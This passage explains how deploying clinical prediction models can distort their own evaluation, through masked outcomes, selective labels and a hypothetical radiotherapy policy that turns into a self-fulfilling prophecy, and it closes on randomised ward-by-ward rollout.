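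The figure for unflagged patients stays valid if the model affects care only through its alerts, so staff can keep monitoring it. For flagged patients, the hospital could withhold alerts for a few chosen at random, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 40 restores both original figures. Their method assumes that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, which no one can confirm from the data.

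Using a model can also hide outcomes. If a lender rejects everyone with a low score, it never learns which of them would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts has the same label, so the visible data can't reveal mistakes about the people it rejects. A hospital that uses a model to decide who gets a definitive test can avoid this problem by also testing a small random share of unflagged patients.

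Feedback is most dangerous when it makes a harmful policy look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited from it.

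Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, with six-month survival of 60% and 50% respectively. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%. The model's AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the extra deaths, which the model helped cause, widen the gap in survival between the two groups.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simple setting, that a model whose risk estimates are well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment, because its use has not changed outcomes. To learn whether the model helps patients, the sixth hospital could introduce it ward by ward in random order and compare how patients fare in wards with and without it.
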